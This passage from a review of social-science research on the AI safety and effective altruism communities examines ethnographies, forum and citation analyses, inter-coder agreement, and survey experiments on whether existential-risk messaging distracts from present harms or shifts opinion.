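Another site of study is forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where people estimate when AI will acquire particular abilities. These estimates inform the field and also help to justify it, since there would be less reason to work on controlling very capable AI now if it were a century away. They also attract recruits, especially when AI advances faster than forecasters expected. Members have to trust that the forecasters are disinterested. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash complained of "a massive burning of the commons" after three people at one organisation left to found a start-up.

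Valenzuela and Harding describe research as the most important of the four. Much of it comes from AI companies and from nonprofits that effective altruists fund. Ahmed and the same colleagues also ran a separate project on what people who work on alignment do. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes it alongside this one. Alignment usually means making AI systems act according to human values, so researchers have to assume that they can identify those values and build them into a machine. Ahmed found no consensus among them on how to measure progress. But much of the work depends less on moral conviction than this definition suggests, since two researchers with different ethics can still agree on whether a training method made a model more honest.

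Ahmed considers prize competitions the least important, though they are distinctive. Organisers offer large sums to draw other AI researchers towards safety topics. In 2022 the Future Fund promised up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates of the risk from AI, in either direction. The offer rewarded dissent, which is evidence against the view that the community is simply closed, but dissenters had to argue about probabilities and so accept the fund's way of posing the question.

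### How far the evidence goes

Ahmed and her colleagues contend that these groups form one coherent epistemic community, and that moral convictions and knowledge claims have fused in its culture. Their first claim is weakened because they started from the Future Fund. A funder's grants are a poor sample for judging how much a field depends on that funder's philosophy, since people without ties to it are less likely to receive them. The grants can also include people with little interest in the philosophy. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching and had thought of it as just another grant.

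Members themselves see several communities. *aog's Shortform* distinguishes two clusters. Members of the first, around MIRI, LessWrong and Pause AI, expect catastrophe and want to pause or stop AI development. Members of the second, around Redwood Research, the testing organisation METR and Anthropic, work on practical safety techniques. Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by shared values and methods, and both clusters might fit within one such community. Under Haas's stricter definition, which also requires a shared policy goal, they look like two communities.

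On a simple definition of "AI safety", any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts, including work on biased hiring software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about it. A sociologist who studies only people who use the label will therefore tend to find a narrower community than one who studies everyone working to make AI safer.

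Other authors have overstated what the study shows. It offers an initial "landscape" of the community and deliberately leaves in-depth study of rival communities, such as AI ethics researchers, to others. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study when describing a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking", but a description of four sites cannot measure that influence. Frazier (2024) is more careful in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He sees signs of the community's political relevance in an AI roadmap by a group of American senators, but doubts that anyone can yet say how much the community has achieved.

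### Public and internal language

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, compares what effective altruism's leaders tell the public with what members tell each other. Newspapers have often described the movement as a campaign for evidence-based charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets. When its co-founder William MacAskill published a book on the distant future in 2022, many journalists thought the movement had changed direction. Gleiberman argues that AI and existential risk had been central to it from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight".

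In her account, the movement uses phrases such as "doing good" for two different projects. Its public material about global poverty gives it credibility and brings in recruits. Some recruits then move through a "funnel" towards the core project, which she traces to transhumanism, the movement to enhance or transcend the human body through technology. As early as 2012, MacAskill wrote that new members "tend to start off concerned about global poverty or animal suffering" and are often persuaded later by the arguments about existential risk.

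Gleiberman read the effective altruism movement's online discussions for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums. She also traced funding between organisations and used web archives to recover deleted pages and track changes in mission statements. She chose not to interview members because the movement publishes guides on how to talk to outsiders, and its central organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, advises members to consult it before giving interviews. In October 2022 she asked the centre whether it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. The centre asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, so she got the title deeds from the land registry.

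The texts show convincingly that the interest in AI was old, but it is harder to show that leaders used poverty as bait. Most organisations talk differently to newcomers and to experts, and MacAskill's remark could also describe people who honestly changed their minds after hearing an argument. The guides are better evidence, since their authors openly discuss how to present the movement. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had similarly found people on forums proposing to omit or play down a project's ties to effective altruism. But Gleiberman quotes MacAskill and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours complaining in public that people wrongly reduce the movement to charity for the poor. Leaders who depended on that misunderstanding would have had little reason to correct it.

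Gleiberman's sample also favours her thesis somewhat. She gave priority to leaders, to posts that moderators recommended, and to posts about communication and recruitment, so strategy is probably more prominent in her sample than in members' ordinary conversation. Forum posts are also public, and she acknowledges that people on the forums perform effective altruism as well as discuss it, so the posts differ less from interviews than her choice of method implies.

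### Malaria, meat and machines

Comparing causes can show which habits are common across effective altruism and which are specific to people who fear AI. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) combined three studies they had begun separately, on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells), and transhumanism and existential risk. For those studies they had interviewed 177 people in total, and they added 40 interviews for the joint paper, 15 of them on AI safety.

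The three sociologists argue that effective altruists do much more in all three areas than give money away. Effective altruists turn a philosophical view into rankings, forecasts and estimates of efficiency, which the sociologists call "philanthropic metric work", and use these tools to challenge established experts and redirect research. Whether the beneficiaries are the global poor, animals or future people, the tools help determine what counts as a global problem.

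Health campaigners introduced the label "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s to win donations for illnesses that got less attention than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later became director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated how much good one more dollar would do in each research programme, rather than the average good per dollar already spent. He classed the three big diseases as neglected too, because they also lacked money. Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases, but his figures helped the charity Giving What We Can justify its recommendations.

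Whether an AI problem seems neglected also depends on what is counted. According to Ahmed, 80,000 Hours once treated AI safety as neglected because everybody seemed to be working on AI ethics instead. That conclusion depends on counting safety and ethics separately, just as Dalton's depended on including malaria.

Taillandier and colleagues found that members often criticize the movement themselves. One interviewee asked how far a clever non-expert could get by reading. Another gave mostly to a malaria charity and described the expected values in longtermist arguments as "kind of like magic numbers". This person evidently knew the case for the distant future and was unmoved by it, which fits poorly with the idea that poverty is merely the entrance to a funnel. Gleiberman could answer that most people who enter a funnel are expected to drop out. Gleiberman also explains the movement's turn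 to AI as a long-standing agenda coming into the open, while Taillandier and colleagues see a continuing contest between members who want steady, expert-led progress and members who hope for technological breakthroughs and radical social change. The methods may account for part of this disagreement, since interviews are better suited to finding such a contest and leaders' texts to finding an agenda.

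Metric work has different consequences in the three areas. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised an estimate of what deworming treatments achieve after a review found serious errors in the underlying figures. Effective altruists learned habits of estimation on malaria nets, where evidence sometimes corrected them. Evidence corrects those habits much less in AI safety, because nobody can run a trial on whether a grant reduced the chance of extinction.

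### Reformers, journalists and members

Some safety researchers accept much of the diagnosis. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, argued for a broader field using a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. The result concerns a machine that optimises a measure omitting some of the things a person cares about. Under certain assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the machine sacrifices whatever the measure omits. Hadfield-Menell asked the audience to imagine that each omitted thing matters to a different person. The people left out then end up worse off than before. Members of the audience questioned the proof's assumption that the things people value are independent of one another. The proof is also about who counts in a system's objective, so applying it to who belongs to a research community requires the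 further assumption that researchers overlook what outsiders value.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) interprets Ahmed and her colleagues' study as describing a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation. He proposes eight rules that would let outsiders check the field's claims, such as registering hypotheses in advance and commissioning at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim.

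Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field, but his test is hard to pass because a replication normally comes after the original paper, which therefore cannot cite it. He also coded the ten papers alone, though he is recruiting a second coder for a larger sample. Above all, he examined no papers from other parts of AI, where he says replications are also uncommon.

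Journalists have added evidence of personal and financial ties. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A former employee of a leading AI company set up METR, which has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. People at AI companies often have friends, partners or housemates at the groups that scrutinise those companies. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. The article's more worrying claim is that a few funders and leaders can make a research topic fashionable. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, for instance, attributes the popularity of one technique for examining the inside of models partly to the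 sentiments of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders.

Members mostly defend their habits as a response to how fast the field moves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring someone he already knows saves him the work of vetting a stranger. aog makes the more interesting argument that close-knit "intellectual scenes" produce new ideas because members share a framework in which unusual thoughts make sense. This may well be true, but it is a weaker defence of how a community tests ideas, since people with the same framework are likely to overlook the same mistakes.

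Some reasons are less principled. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in machine learning venues, they said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

### Studying people who answer back

Each method of access has a drawback. Gleiberman studied the movement from a distance, so she can document what leaders wrote but not what recruits understood. Ahmed, who recommends Gleiberman's work, asked on Overthink whether people who join know that the public and core versions of effective altruism differ. She described most of her own interviewees as "very earnest", and some did not identify as effective altruists.

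Insiders gain access to these communities more easily but bring their own assumptions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is an interview study conducted from within the field between March 2023 and February 2024. Participants had to answer from their own understanding without deferring to others, and the interviewer asked what big mistakes the community had made. But another question asked them to imagine a world that had avoided catastrophe and explain how, which is of little use to someone who doubts that a catastrophe was coming.

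The people under study also read the results and respond. At Stanford, audience members told Ahmed that many researchers now worried about the next five to ten years more than the distant future, and that safety researchers disagreed among themselves over basic concepts. Such replies can correct a study, but members who have seen their forum posts quoted may become more guarded, which would make the next study harder. Some members will be unimpressed by the research. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), technical researchers in AI safety and ethics are more likely to undervalue research that collects data directly from people, partly because they know little about its methods.

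### Would any young field look like this?

The AI risk community has its own forums, funders and favourite books, and other fields had similar beginnings. The "phage group", a small network that formed in the 1940s around the physicist Max Delbrück, strongly influenced early molecular biology. Its members trained newcomers at a summer course and circulated results informally, the Rockefeller Foundation supported some of the early work, and Erwin Schrödinger's short book *What Is Life?* drew several physicists into biology. Ahmed makes a similar point about AI as a whole, whose name John McCarthy coined while seeking money from the same foundation. When people ask her whether AI safety has distorted philanthropy, think tanks and polling, she answers that it uses these institutions as intended.

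Critics of AI safety have similar habits. Jenna Burrell, who edited the First Monday issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping about the community they described, and the editors wanted a more supportive process. Safety researchers who post on the Alignment Forum instead of submitting to unsympathetic conferences could give a similar reason. Under the symmetry principle, a sociologist who calls one practice insular must also call the other insular.

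Funding from a few donors, informal publication and friendship between colleagues are therefore weak evidence that AI safety is unusual. It is more distinctive in that its most important claim is about an event nobody can observe in advance, whereas Delbrück's group could find out within days whether an experiment on viruses had worked. Few young sciences have also depended so heavily on the companies whose products they examine. A proper test would compare AI safety with several other fields at the same age, including one that failed, but none of these studies attempts this.

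### What may have dated

Much of this evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, when the community was small and much of its debate was public. The claim that AI safety is neglected has held up least well, and Ahmed was already calling it out of date by 2024. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Recruits who arrive through an ordinary computer science department may not share the early members' philosophy. The community has also lost whatever control it had over who acts on its ideas. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack inspired by the same "doomer" writings that circulate among insiders. Insiders condemned the attack, while other opponents of AI celebrated it.

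The findings about funding and personal ties have probably lasted better, since the main donor is still the same organisation under a new name. Forums are a poorer guide than they were. Around 2022 the large AI companies began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications, and said that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Some government work is hidden too, such as the classified American benchmark. Someone who repeated Gleiberman's four years of reading today would miss the papers that companies held back and those that researchers never started. Interviews with former employees can fill part of the gap, though people who leave a company and talk to outsiders are more likely to be unhappy with it than those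 who stay.

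## Counting themes and citations across many texts

In most of the studies described so far, someone read every text. That limits a study to a few dozen documents or, with years of work, to the 4,836 that Gleiberman analysed. Quoting three alarming forum posts also doesn't show that they are typical. To find out how common a theme is, or whether it is spreading, researchers have to count, increasingly with software.

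### How a pile of texts becomes a number

A researcher first decides which texts belong in the corpus, usually using a search term, a forum tag or a list of conferences. The researcher then writes a codebook that defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases. People label a sample by hand, and the researcher uses their examples to train or instruct a program that labels the rest. Finally, the researcher compares the program's labels with human ones to estimate how often the program is wrong.

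Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for papers on AI safety or AI ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact", and tested them on 225 papers they had already sorted. The keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. But the safety keywords also matched 41 per cent of the papers that were not about safety, and the ethics keywords matched 56 per cent of those that were not about ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model read the title and abstract of each of the 11,831 papers that matched a keyword, and it kept 6,442. The 91 and 80 per cent figures may also be too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys of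 the field that had supplied the keywords.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Researchers judge a program against human labels, so they need to know how reliable those labels are. To check this, they might have two coders read the same 100 forum posts and decide whether each is about existential risk.

| | Coder B: existential | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: existential | 45 | 5 | 50 |
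| Coder A: not | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 85 posts, so observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that could be luck. Coder A calls half the posts existential and coder B calls 55 per cent existential. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "existential" for 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of the posts and both would say "not" for 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

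κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agreed perfectly. Researchers usually call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement.

The same 85 per cent agreement is much less impressive when coders give nearly every post the same label, because they will then agree most of the time even if they read carelessly. If both coders had said "existential" for 80 posts and neither had for 5, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.78 and kappa only 0.32.

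In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used two language models to judge whether safety or ethics was central enough to each paper for it to be included. The models agreed 85 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed. Another measure, less sensitive to lopsided labels, gave 0.79. The low kappa still matters, since the models probably agreed poorly about which papers to exclude.

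Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two people who checked 120 of the language model's decisions. They give the number 111 beside it, and 111 ÷ 120 is exactly 0.925, so the reported value seems to be raw agreement rather than kappa. If the labels were evenly split, kappa would be 0.85, which is still very good.

Some researchers reject checks by a second coder. *Method, Mind, and Morality* warns against requiring them for interpretive work, and one person coded all of its interviews. Relying on one coder is reasonable for understanding what people mean, but less so for claiming that one theme is more common than another.

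### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

One research team applied the whole procedure to LessWrong. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and classified 884 of them.

The team first used a program to sort the posts and comments into 108 topics, each summarised by a few typical words. They discovered only by reading the posts that some of these words were misleading. The words "agi", "think", "like" and "don't" in one topic came from members writing "I think" and "I don't think", not from discussions of machines that think. In another topic, "actor" mostly referred to human "bad actors", although it had suggested language models acting on their own.

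They drew two labels from their reading. Posts on "abstract" risk make philosophical arguments about future systems, such as a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips. Posts on "tangible" risk cover the misuse of existing models. In one, the authors report stripping the safety training from a freely available model for less than $200.

The team then wrote 32 example sentences for each label. A program converted the sentences and posts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and gave each post the label whose examples it more closely resembled. To test the program, three people labelled 40 posts, with any two of them agreeing on about 80 per cent, and then discussed the posts to reach a consensus. The program matched that consensus on 85 per cent of the posts. Because the sample was small, the program's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 93 per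 cent.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent after it. When the team excluded posts that the program classified with low confidence and scored the rest on a continuous scale, they found a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations towards tangible risk. The shift after GPT-4, released in March 2023, was about 0.3, and it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the clearest posts. The two releases came 15 weeks apart, so their effects are difficult to separate.

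Another problem is that one of the model sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, which it says users can "jailbreak", or trick into producing harmful content. Posts written after ChatGPT's release may resemble the tangible sentences more closely just because they name the product. Even a post arguing that ChatGPT's successors will exterminate humanity would gain tangible points. The team could test for this by deleting product names and running the program again. A real shift towards discussing existing models is still quite likely, since members suddenly had a powerful one to experiment with.

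The team also asked whether different people wrote the two kinds of post. The two topics they began with had only 3.8 per cent of their authors in common, which suggested separate groups. In the whole corpus, however, they found that 94 per cent of authors had written both kinds, and they concluded that most members discuss the full range of risks. The 94 per cent can hardly apply to all 454 authors, because the corpus has only about 900 posts and someone who wrote a single post cannot appear under both labels. Among the clearest posts, the overlap fell to 2.3 per cent.

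These figures fit a forum where regular authors mostly write posts that mix the two kinds of risk, and few write posts purely about each. They count against the idea that LessWrong contains separate groups of philosophers and engineers. They don't show that members agree, since two people can write about the same risks and want opposite policies.

### Newspapers, tweets and interviews

*Method, Mind, and Morality* covers far more text, with 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts, dating from 2018 to 2024. Its authors, Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans, used a program to find groups of words with related meanings, then named the groups themselves. They called one group from the tweets "Existential Risk". Its typical words are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", so a count of this topic would include hopes as well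 as fears.

They used the topics as prompts in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part in both years. Interviewees struggled with questions that the newspapers presented as settled. A salesman called Simon said in 2021 that nobody was fully accountable for an AI system, because people build "bits on bits on bits on bits". In 2023 he said that a computer is only as biased as its data. Another interviewee, Manish, thought developers who blamed the data were closing their eyes. A topic model can detect that bias is a common subject, but not that people in the industry disagree about who should answer for it, or that one person gives different answers in different years.

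From both kinds of material, Anthis and his colleagues identify three debates: whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. AI risk writing contributes to all three. But the interviewees are not typical of the people who write about AI risk. Anthis recruited them from people attending AI events on LinkedIn, and many were managers or data scientists.

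### Where arguments diverge

Counting topics doesn't show how an argument fits together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to recover whole chains of reasoning from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI and broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and produced a final version. Each premise was labelled as a current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. The process yielded 1,943 conclusions.

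For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. The models classified 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, then searched for the premises on which each pair differed. They set aside any disagreement that would disappear if another were resolved, and called the rest "roots".

One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects good AI systems to block bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy, in a different episode, argued that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but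 get no second chance with existential risks.

The overall figures follow the same pattern. The two columns below would match if people disagreed about each type of premise as often as they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

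Disputes over existential risk on the podcast are therefore mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause. Values mattered more in a smaller set of arguments about AI companions, although that difference could be due to chance. Koçak and colleagues cite another project in which experts with opposing views debated AI risk for months and also differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

The method depends heavily on filling in unstated premises. About three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one, and values were the type most often left unstated. The models supply these premises by assuming that each speaker intended to be coherent, so they may give a muddled or joking guest a tidier argument than he made. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked the chains against the models' summaries and not the original conversations,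 so they could not have noticed errors in the summaries.

### Are safety and ethics two sealed camps?

People often describe AI safety and AI ethics as rival communities, one worried about future catastrophe and the other about present injustice. To measure the gap, Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom, because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, while co-authors have clearly worked together. They report that 83.1 per cent of links in the co-authorship network connect authors in the same category, and call the divide "structural".

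Part of that figure follows from the way they label authors. An author counts as purely safety only if all the keywords in their papers are safety keywords, and the same rule applies to ethics. A joint paper counts towards both authors' labels, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written one together, because it would have made at least one of them "mixed". Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which the labels were randomly shuffled. Shuffling breaks the connection between papers and labels, so the comparison exaggerates the divide.

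By other measures in the same study, the field appears much more open. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent are mixed. Roytburg and Miller also calculated what share of author pairs are linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. The share is 23.6 per cent for two safety authors, 16.9 per cent for a safety author and an ethics author, and 15.0 per cent for two ethics authors, so ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, an arrangement Roytburg and Miller consider fragile. However, the figure is still 53 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network.

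Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Based on these scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers fell into a category called "disengagement". Of the rest, 72 acknowledge the other field but keep to their own agenda, 59 try to bridge the two, and 32 attack the other side.

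Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they give the lowest engagement score to any paper that doesn't mention the other field. Someone who has found a faster way to test image classifiers has no reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics, so leaving it out is not a refusal. The most informative result may be that only 32 papers, fewer than 1 per cent, are confrontational, which would surprise anyone who knew the dispute only from open letters and social media. The two fields also share several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

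All these maps depend on what counts as safety. In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and selected 383 papers. The largest group concerned noisy data and unusual inputs, which are ordinary engineering problems. Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences using a much narrower definition, based on the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, and put most work on noisy data and unusual inputs in a separate class. By their definition, safety grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics.

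Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about deceptive scheming, controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and concluded that research on catastrophe is nearly absent. That conclusion is too strong, because each paper received a single main topic. Interpretability work motivated by fear of an AI takeover, for example, counts only as interpretability. The corpus also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of this research first appears.

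### Counts and close reading

The two approaches support each other on some points. Silva and Oduro found that abstracts of safety papers tend to name what a model does, with words like "attacks" and "jailbreak", while ethics abstracts name the people affected. Oldenburg and Papyshev found a similar contrast between MIRI's account of superintelligence and DAIR's concern for marginalised communities. Counting shows that the contrast extends well beyond these two organisations' manifestos.

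Counting also corrects the impression that the camps have little in common, which close reading can easily create. Analysts who choose one manifesto per camp will usually get that impression, because people write manifestos to set themselves apart. The mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network rarely write manifestos, so a critical discourse analyst would probably never come across them.

Software is much worse at recognising what a writer is doing with words. A program that measures similarity will probably give the same label to a post that defends the paperclip story and one that ridicules it. It also ignores the audience. An interviewee in *Method, Mind, and Morality* who worked with AI told relatives "I just sell data", and Gleiberman found effective altruists discussing how to describe their movement to outsiders. Pooling such texts averages statements made to different people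 for different reasons.

Counting published papers also cannot show why other research was not done. Silva and Oduro found that about 1 per cent of safety papers study people directly, compared with about 10 per cent of ethics papers, and attribute the gap to the safety field's narrow idea of whose harm matters. *Studying People to Study AI*, based on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, adds a more mundane explanation. The researchers' main obstacles to such work were a lack of time, money and access to participants, and many also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. Some safety researchers would therefore have liked to do more of this work than the published papers show.

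## Evidence on whether the texts change opinion and policy

Neither close reading nor counting can show whether readers believed a warning, since a text written to persuade may fail. Even if a text persuades many people, the law may not change.

The two main methods are randomized survey experiments, which measure effects on opinion, and policy tracing, which looks for effects on government decisions. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read a particular text or none, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and earlier opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the reading caused the difference. Policy tracing has no control group, because researchers can't observe what would have happened without a text such as the 2023 extinction statement. Instead, they follow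 wording and people from the text to a decision, check that events happened in the right order, and consider what officials would have done anyway.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Critics of AI risk writing often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

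Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

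The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
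| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted these readers from immediate harm, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Only one of the seven is, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Study 3 gives a better estimate of the same effect because each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Based on its results, the true change probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential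 harm, whatever they had read.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but participants rated each risk separately and could mark all of them as serious. Distraction is more likely where people have to choose. A foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both biased software and AI takeover, and a legislature can hold only a limited number of hearings. Researchers would need grant records, newsroom decisions and committee agendas to test for distraction in these settings. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction, contrasting the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Even a shift in funding would not prove distraction, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment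 boom and the alarm, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests.

Readers have sometimes overstated the study's findings. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support Hoes's statement, but they do not show whether discussing long-term risks distracts funders and legislators.

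### Longer texts and live audiences

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, the participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the question about society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, they were 37 times more likely, but this result is less certain than the figure suggests because the surveys before and after the reading used different questions about testing, always in the same order. The result for fear of losing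 control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given the packet participants had read. Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for the packet, since they mainly wanted to check that a text could change opinions in one sitting.

In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human terms, such as how models "think", and the other half replaced them with terms such as "mechanisms". The choice of terms made little or no difference to most opinions. Within a single session, a text's topic seems to matter more than whether its sentences make the machine an agent, a feature critical discourse analysts consider very important. Hou and colleagues warn that years of exposure to human terms could still have an effect.

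*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them.

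The attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. The survey waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known before it, and hearing him may have changed their answers. Differences between audiences were much larger than the effect of the event. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of attendees agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

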